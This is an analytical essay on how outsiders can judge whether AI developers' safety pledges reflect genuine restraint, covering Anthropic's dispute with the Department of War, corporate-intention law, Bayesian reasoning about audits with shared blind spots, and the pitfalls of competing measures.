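The executives were trying to persuade a court that the harm was serious. The individual deals in the middle of the table add up to about $300 million, much of it delayed or only hoped for. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, published the same month, Amodei (2026) assured customers that the designation did not affect the "vast majority" of them. Each account suited its audience, though both can be true, since Amodei was describing the legal reach of the Pentagon's letter and the executives were describing how nervous customers behaved.

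In April an appeals court said Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By September Anthropic put the lost business at billions of dollars (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). To test that figure, an outsider would need the sales forecasts Anthropic made before the dispute and a list of the customers that later left.

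The final cost also depends on the courts. In August a federal judge struck down one of two designations as unlawful retaliation and blocked the wider bans. In September the appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The company has warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

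Anthropic may have gained something too. In a news report on Lightsource, Barbara Booth credits the dispute with helping its brand among consumers. On 28 February Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store, ahead of ChatGPT. Anthropic's revenue also grew quickly that spring, but its coding tools were already selling well, so the refusal can't explain much of that growth. Demand was so strong that Anthropic was short of computing power, so it could have sold other buyers some of the capacity that lost customers would have used. The net loss may therefore have been smaller than the table suggests.

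### What the refusal shows

The relevant cost for judging Anthropic's intentions is the one its leaders expected when they refused. The Pentagon contract was worth at most 1.4% of a year's revenue at February's rate, so losing it alone would have cost the company little, but the threat of wider retaliation made refusal riskier. If the leaders saw a 25% chance of losing a further $3 billion, refusing had an expected cost of $950 million, including the contract. A developer with no objection to the two uses would have had reason to refuse only if it expected to gain at least that much in customers, staff and reputation.

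Its leaders may have thought lasting retaliation was less likely than that, since a supplier takes less risk in holding out when it knows the customer needs its product. The judge who ruled for Anthropic in August noted that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with the company even after designating it a risk (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)).

Anthropic's reasons for the two limits also differ. It told Reuters that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A purely commercial supplier might refuse that use too, for fear of being blamed if a weapon failed. Anthropic opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, a reason that is harder to explain as commercial caution.

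After the government retaliated, Anthropic declared that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. It held to that position as its losses mounted, which showed that it had not refused simply because it underestimated them. But after the declaration, backing down would have embarrassed Anthropic in front of its staff and customers, so its persistence is partly evidence of how damaging a retreat had become.

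The refusal also covered only two uses, autonomous weapons and surveillance. Just Security points out that the American military had already used Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran. On the day Hegseth set his deadline, Anthropic removed the implied commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The refusal gives an outsider good reason to trust Anthropic more on those two uses, but little more reason to expect it to hold back a dangerous model when a rival is about to launch one.

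### Withdrawals the companies did not choose

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and they returned on 1 July. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order. Anthropic plainly wanted to keep the models on the market, so withdrawing them does not count as restraint.

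OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 after a government request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A request leaves a company more choice than an order, but OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic after Anthropic refused the Pentagon. OpenAI's agreement is therefore weak evidence of what it would have done unprompted. Launch plans written before the request would be better evidence, as would how quickly OpenAI widened access once the government stopped objecting.

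### Limits a developer chose for itself

A developer that limits a release without government pressure may have both safety and commercial reasons for doing so. In 2020 OpenAI offered its language model GPT-3 only through an online service and kept the weights to itself. This let it cut off customers who misused the model, charge for every use and stop competitors from copying the model. OpenAI gave both safety and revenue as reasons, but because the decision served both, it doesn't show which mattered more. OpenAI's treatment of a large customer with a dangerous use in mind would have been better evidence.

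Anthropic said it postponed its next training run to improve security and alignment, but it may have had commercial reasons too. Chips that aren't training a model can serve paying customers, and a company preparing to sell shares may want to look careful. Computing records could help show whether Anthropic lost money by waiting. If the chips stood idle or ran security tests during the delay, it gave up income. If they served customers, the delay may have paid for itself and would be much weaker evidence that Anthropic was willing to lose money for safety.

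## Inferring intention from the record

Records of idle chips may show that a developer lost money by waiting. But predicting whether it would wait again requires judging its intentions, and a company's intentions can differ from those of every person who runs it.

### Whose intention?

List and Pettit, in *Group agency*, argue that some organisations are agents over and above their members. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, requires an agent to have only beliefs about how things are, goals, and the ability to act on both, and he accepts that even a thermostat could qualify. A company can meet the definition through its procedures, for example if managers must act on whatever test result the company has recorded.

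List uses a three-judge court to show how a group can reach a verdict that none of its members holds. The same thing could happen at a developer whose rules allow a release only if three conditions are met:

| | Do the safeguards work? | Are the weights secure? | Can staff respond to misuse? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
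| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the rule is applied to the majority's answers |

If the committee votes on each condition and then applies the rule, it releases the model, but if it votes on the release itself, it unanimously holds the model back. An assessor who interviewed all three members without learning the voting procedure could predict the wrong decision. Philosophers who think only individuals have intentions would describe the case differently, but they would need the same information to predict the outcome.

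Courts have long had to define a company's state of mind. Under the traditional English test, a company was criminally liable only if someone who represented its "directing mind and will" committed the offence, according to HSF Kramer's *corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences*. A company can escape blame under such a test when many people each do a little wrong. After the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, but according to List, nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the harm.

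Since 29 June 2026, a British company can be liable for any kind of offence that a senior manager commits. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) explains that whether someone counts as a senior manager depends on their real influence over decisions, whatever their job title. An assessor can borrow that idea by listing the people who have stopped a release or forced one through. But a conviction may reveal little about what the company was trying to do, because a company can be liable even when it was the victim of its manager's crime.

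Australian prosecutors can also prove a company's intention by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Their evidence can include what staff reasonably expected a senior manager to authorise. The Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence* advises that someone in the company must still have had the intention, though it notes that Professor Eric Colvin thinks the culture alone could be enough.

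In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, the law professor Bant (2025) looks for a company's intention in its systems as people actually run them. She imagines a cook who claims to be following a cake recipe but produces pancakes. One batch might be a mistake, though Bant would make the cook prove it. If the cook keeps producing pancakes and changes nothing, the natural conclusion is that the cook means to make them.

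Two Australian High Court judges used similar reasoning in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), a case about a college that enrolled students on government loans. According to the judgment, the college had removed safeguards against a known risk of enrolling unsuitable or unwitting people. The two judges found that it had acted knowingly and intentionally. Bant accepts that the court endorsed her approach only in part.

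If a developer's engineers keep using a model that company policy forbids them to use, her approach suggests checking when somebody with the power to stop them found out. Breaches before that date may come from poor coordination, which Crilly and colleagues found in some of the firms they studied. If breaches continue for months afterwards, a mistake is a much less likely explanation. But an assessor estimating probabilities shouldn't adopt Bant's burden of proof, because a company's failure to prove a mistake doesn't make intention certain.

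Even a correct judgement about intention can go out of date. A committee that voted three to two to hold back one model may release the next after a single member leaves. A company that sells shares to the public gains owners who never agreed to its pledge. A safety team may have won the last internal argument only because the launch was already late. Past conduct is also a poor guide to situations the leaders have never faced. Leaders who turned down $50 million might still accept $5 billion. Patell and Guest make the same point about governments, whose officials have never held the degree of power that advanced AI might bring.

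### From evidence to odds

Suppose a "sincere" developer is one that would keep the example pledge for the next year if a breach became worth $50 million, and a "pretender" is one that would not. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence on the odds that a developer is sincere:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of this evidence from a sincere developer ÷ chance of it from a pretender)

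An assessor who starts at even odds, or 50%, would reach these conclusions after one audit:

| Audit | Sincere developers that pass | Pretenders that pass | Confidence in sincerity after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| Strict | 95% | 20% | 83% | 6% |
| Useless | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |

For the strict audit, the odds after a pass are 1 × 95 ÷ 20, or 4.75 to 1, a probability of about 83%. The useless audit passes both kinds of developer equally often, so its result doesn't help tell them apart.

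An assessor's initial estimate still matters after an audit. If a developer has broken earlier pledges, the assessor might reasonably start with a 20% probability that its restraint is genuine. Passing the strict audit would raise that to only 54%, roughly where the assessor would have started with an unknown developer.

Nobody knows these pass rates exactly. One way to estimate them is to plant false entries in a set of records, with the developer's consent, and count how many the auditors find. If an assessor can say only that between 20% and 70% of pretenders would pass, they should conclude from a pass that the developer is between 58% and 83% likely to be sincere.

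An audit that catches every breach can still be weak evidence of sincerity, because pretenders keep a pledge while it suits them. If half of all pretenders had no reason to break the pledge during the audited year, at least half would deserve to pass, and a pass would raise an assessor's confidence from 50% to no more than 66%. An audit can meet the strict standard in the table only if it covers a period when most pretenders would have been tempted to break the pledge.

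### Why ten clean audits may be no better than two

If two strict audits were independent, the assessor could multiply the odds by 4.75 twice and reach a probability of 96%. But if both audits rely on the same access log, a pretender that keeps its breaches out of that log will pass both.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a formula from reliability engineering to describe this problem for AI auditors. If *b* is the chance that a problem falls in a blind spot the auditors share, and *m* is the chance that each auditor misses it otherwise, then:

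chance that *k* auditors all miss it = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *m*<sup>*k*</sup>

More auditors shrink the second part but never the first. Suppose 10% of pretenders hide their breaches where none of the auditors looks, and each audit misses one in nine of the rest. A single audit then passes 20% of pretenders, exactly as in the strict example, but further audits add much less:

| Audits passed in a row | Confidence if the audits are independent | Confidence if they share the blind spot |
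|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 96% | 89% |
| 3 | 99% | 89% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 86% |

Confidence eventually falls in the last column because sincere developers sometimes fail by accident. If each audit has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a sincere developer has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm across ten audits. The example assumes that a pretender in the blind spot has tailored its records to the test and never sets off a false alarm, so a perfect run begins to look suspicious.

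Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police identity parades. They started from even odds of guilt and used error rates from experiments with witnesses. If 1% of parades are biased towards identifying the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can make an observer 95% sure of guilt. They also cite an ancient Jewish law under which a court acquitted a defendant if all its judges found him guilty.

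A second audit is most useful when it would fail for different reasons from the first. If the first auditor read the log, the second could compare the cloud provider's bills with the developer's list of jobs. The same applies to AI auditors. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that an auditor built on the same family of models as the system it examines may share that system's blind spots. If the correlation between auditors' mistakes is 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that figure above two.

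### Occasions that tell most

The most informative evidence comes from moments when a sincere developer and a pretender would probably have acted differently.

Conduct that a developer expected nobody to examine is valuable evidence of its intentions because fear of exposure can't explain it. Examples include access logs from before the developer agreed to any audit and cloud provider bills that it never expected to share. Executives who know that a court may read their messages write more carefully, so routine machine records are usually better evidence than email.

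When restraint suddenly becomes more expensive, a developer's response also distinguishes genuine restraint from symbolic compliance, especially if the developer has no time to prepare. For example, a customer might offer $50 million for access to the model a month before the tests finish. A refusal is evidence that the developer's restraint holds at that price. It is only weak evidence that the developer would refuse a larger offer, and weaker still if the developer doubted that the customer would pay.

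When a rival abandons restraint, a developer that held back only because everyone else did loses its reason to continue. A change of course at this point is harder to interpret, because a sincere developer may also make one if it thinks that holding back alone no longer protects anyone. Anthropic gave a similar reason for rewriting its policy. The assessor should therefore look at how the developer changes course. One that announced the change and stayed more cautious than the rival, as OpenAI's framework requires, would look quite different from one that used the rival's launch as an excuse to drop all restraint.

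Bad news that a developer volunteers is good evidence of genuine restraint if the developer could have hidden it and disclosing it was damaging. An announcement made the day before a newspaper publishes the story doesn't count. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex is a mixed case. It disclosed the weakness in the company's internal monitoring before the Midas Project complained, but California law already forbade misleading statements about compliance, so the disclosure may not have been fully voluntary. A developer feigning restraint may also admit small faults to gain trust. One way to detect this is to compare what the developer volunteered with what came out later.

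The assessor should write down which occasions will count as tests before looking at the developer's behaviour, since it is easy to pick one afterwards that supports a favourite conclusion. Each occasion should count only once. Suppose 80% of sincere developers and 20% of pretenders would hold back after a rival's launch. Holding back then raises confidence that a developer is sincere from 50% to 80%. Counting the launch and the greater sacrifice that holding back then involved as two separate tests would wrongly raise it to 94%.

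### The same firms under two measures

A verdict can also depend on which measure the assessor chooses. In *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026) studied 2023 data on 200 large European firms in energy, materials, industry and utilities. They scored each firm against others in its sector on environmental disclosure and on emissions per unit of revenue. If a firm ranked higher on disclosure than on emissions performance, they treated this as a sign of greenwashing.

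They first measured disclosure with scores from CDP, which grades firms' answers to a climate questionnaire. They then replaced these with environmental ratings from the data company LSEG and changed nothing else.

| Characteristic of the firm | Change in the gap, CDP scores | Change in the gap, LSEG ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a leading share index, such as the FTSE 100 | +0.78 | +0.02, which could be chance |
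| Supports a voluntary climate-reporting framework | +0.86 | +0.93 |
| Uses more renewable energy | −0.31 | −0.26 |
| Invests more in environmental projects | −0.22 | −0.12, which could be chance |

Firms in the leading indices looked much more like greenwashers than other firms did under CDP scores, but the difference vanished under LSEG ratings. The two versions of the gap between talk and emissions had a correlation of only 0.54, even though both used the same emissions figures. If the gaps followed bell curves, a correlation that low would mean that about a third of the firms talked too much on one measure and too little on the other.

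The two results that held under both measures also need careful interpretation. Only 19 firms did not support the reporting framework, so the estimate for framework support is shaky. The renewable-energy result may partly reflect how the gap is calculated, because buying renewable power can lower the reported emissions that make up half of it. Neither measure captures deceit, since a firm that candidly reported high emissions could earn a good disclosure score and so look like a greenwasher.

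The study covers one year and only two ratings, but the same problem occurs in AI. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on their published documents, OpenAI came first. Yet if The New Yorker's figure is right, it gave its safety team at most a tenth of the computing power it had promised. A ranking by the share of promised resources delivered might have put it near the bottom. When two reasonable measures disagree, the assessor should publish both results and explain what each one measures.

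### If conduct is bound, does intention matter?

Because judging intentions is so uncertain, one could constrain conduct instead. If a developer can't run its model without a custodian's half of the key, the public is protected for as long as the arrangement lasts, whatever the developer's leaders want. The same restriction applies to a new chief executive.

This argument is strong where a rule can describe the dangerous act precisely, but weaker where the rules are open to interpretation, as when OpenAI and its critics read one row of a safety framework differently. People at the developer also decide which dangers to test for and how hard to look for them, and those decisions are difficult to write into a contract.

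Suppose a developer makes 100 decisions a year that could cause serious harm. Binding rules cover 90 of them and prevent all but one harmful choice, whether the developer is sincere or only pretending to be. In the 10 that the rules don't cover, a sincere developer makes one harmful choice and a pretender makes six. The rules have removed most of the danger from both, but the pretender still makes seven harmful choices a year and the sincere developer makes two. All of that difference comes from the 10 decisions that the rules don't cover.

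Binding rules should therefore take priority over judgements about intention for any act that can be specified and can't be undone, such as publishing a model's weights. Trusting the leaders isn't enough for such acts, because the trust may be misplaced. Judgements about intention are more useful for deciding how closely to watch everything else. The two approaches can also interfere with each other, because tight rules hide what an organisation would have done freely, and threats may weaken its own motivation to comply.

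### A form for the verdict

An assessor should give separate answers about what the developer kept, what keeping it held back and what it is likely to do next. For the hypothetical developer, the result might look like this:

| Question | Finding | Confidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it keep the pledge? | Nobody outside the testing team used the model before it passed | 94% | Some launches may be missing from the list |
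| Did keeping it hold anything back? | The release came 40 days later than the board had planned before the pledge, and cost about $30 million in sales | 75% | A shortage of chips might have delayed it anyway |
| Would it keep the pledge if breaking it became more profitable? | Yes, for the next year, if a breach were worth up to $50 million | 76% | The leaders may change |

The first figure comes mostly from sampling. The assessor began with a 20% probability that at least four of the 200 listed launches had broken the pledge. The auditor examined 105 of them and found no breach. If four launches had broken the pledge, a sample of that size would miss all four only about 5% of the time, so the assessor's probability falls to about 1%. The assessor then allows a 5% chance that a forbidden launch was never listed.

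The second figure is a judgement about how far to believe a budget and a sales forecast, and another careful reader might put it at 60%.

The third figure starts from the 83% that a pass in the strict audit justified. The assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that the same people will be in charge throughout the year, and a 50% chance that any successors would be sincere. The result is 0.8 × 83% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 76%.

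The forecast applies only up to $50 million and only until the end of the year, because the evidence doesn't support anything beyond those limits. It should lapse sooner if the company changes hands or loosens the pledge. It doesn't cover the developer's other promises, since leaders who care about one danger may not care about others.

Averaging the three figures into a score of 82% would make the verdict less useful, because different readers need different figures. A court deciding whether the developer broke a contract needs the first. A legislator deciding whether to rely on voluntary promises or pass a law needs the third, and may reasonably find 76% too low when a failure would be permanent.

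Assessors should publish dated forecasts so that others can check them later. Suppose an assessor gives each of 25 developers a 76% chance of keeping its pledge when tempted to break it. If all 25 are then tempted, we would expect about 19 to keep their pledges. If only 12 do, readers should put much less trust in that assessor's next forecast.
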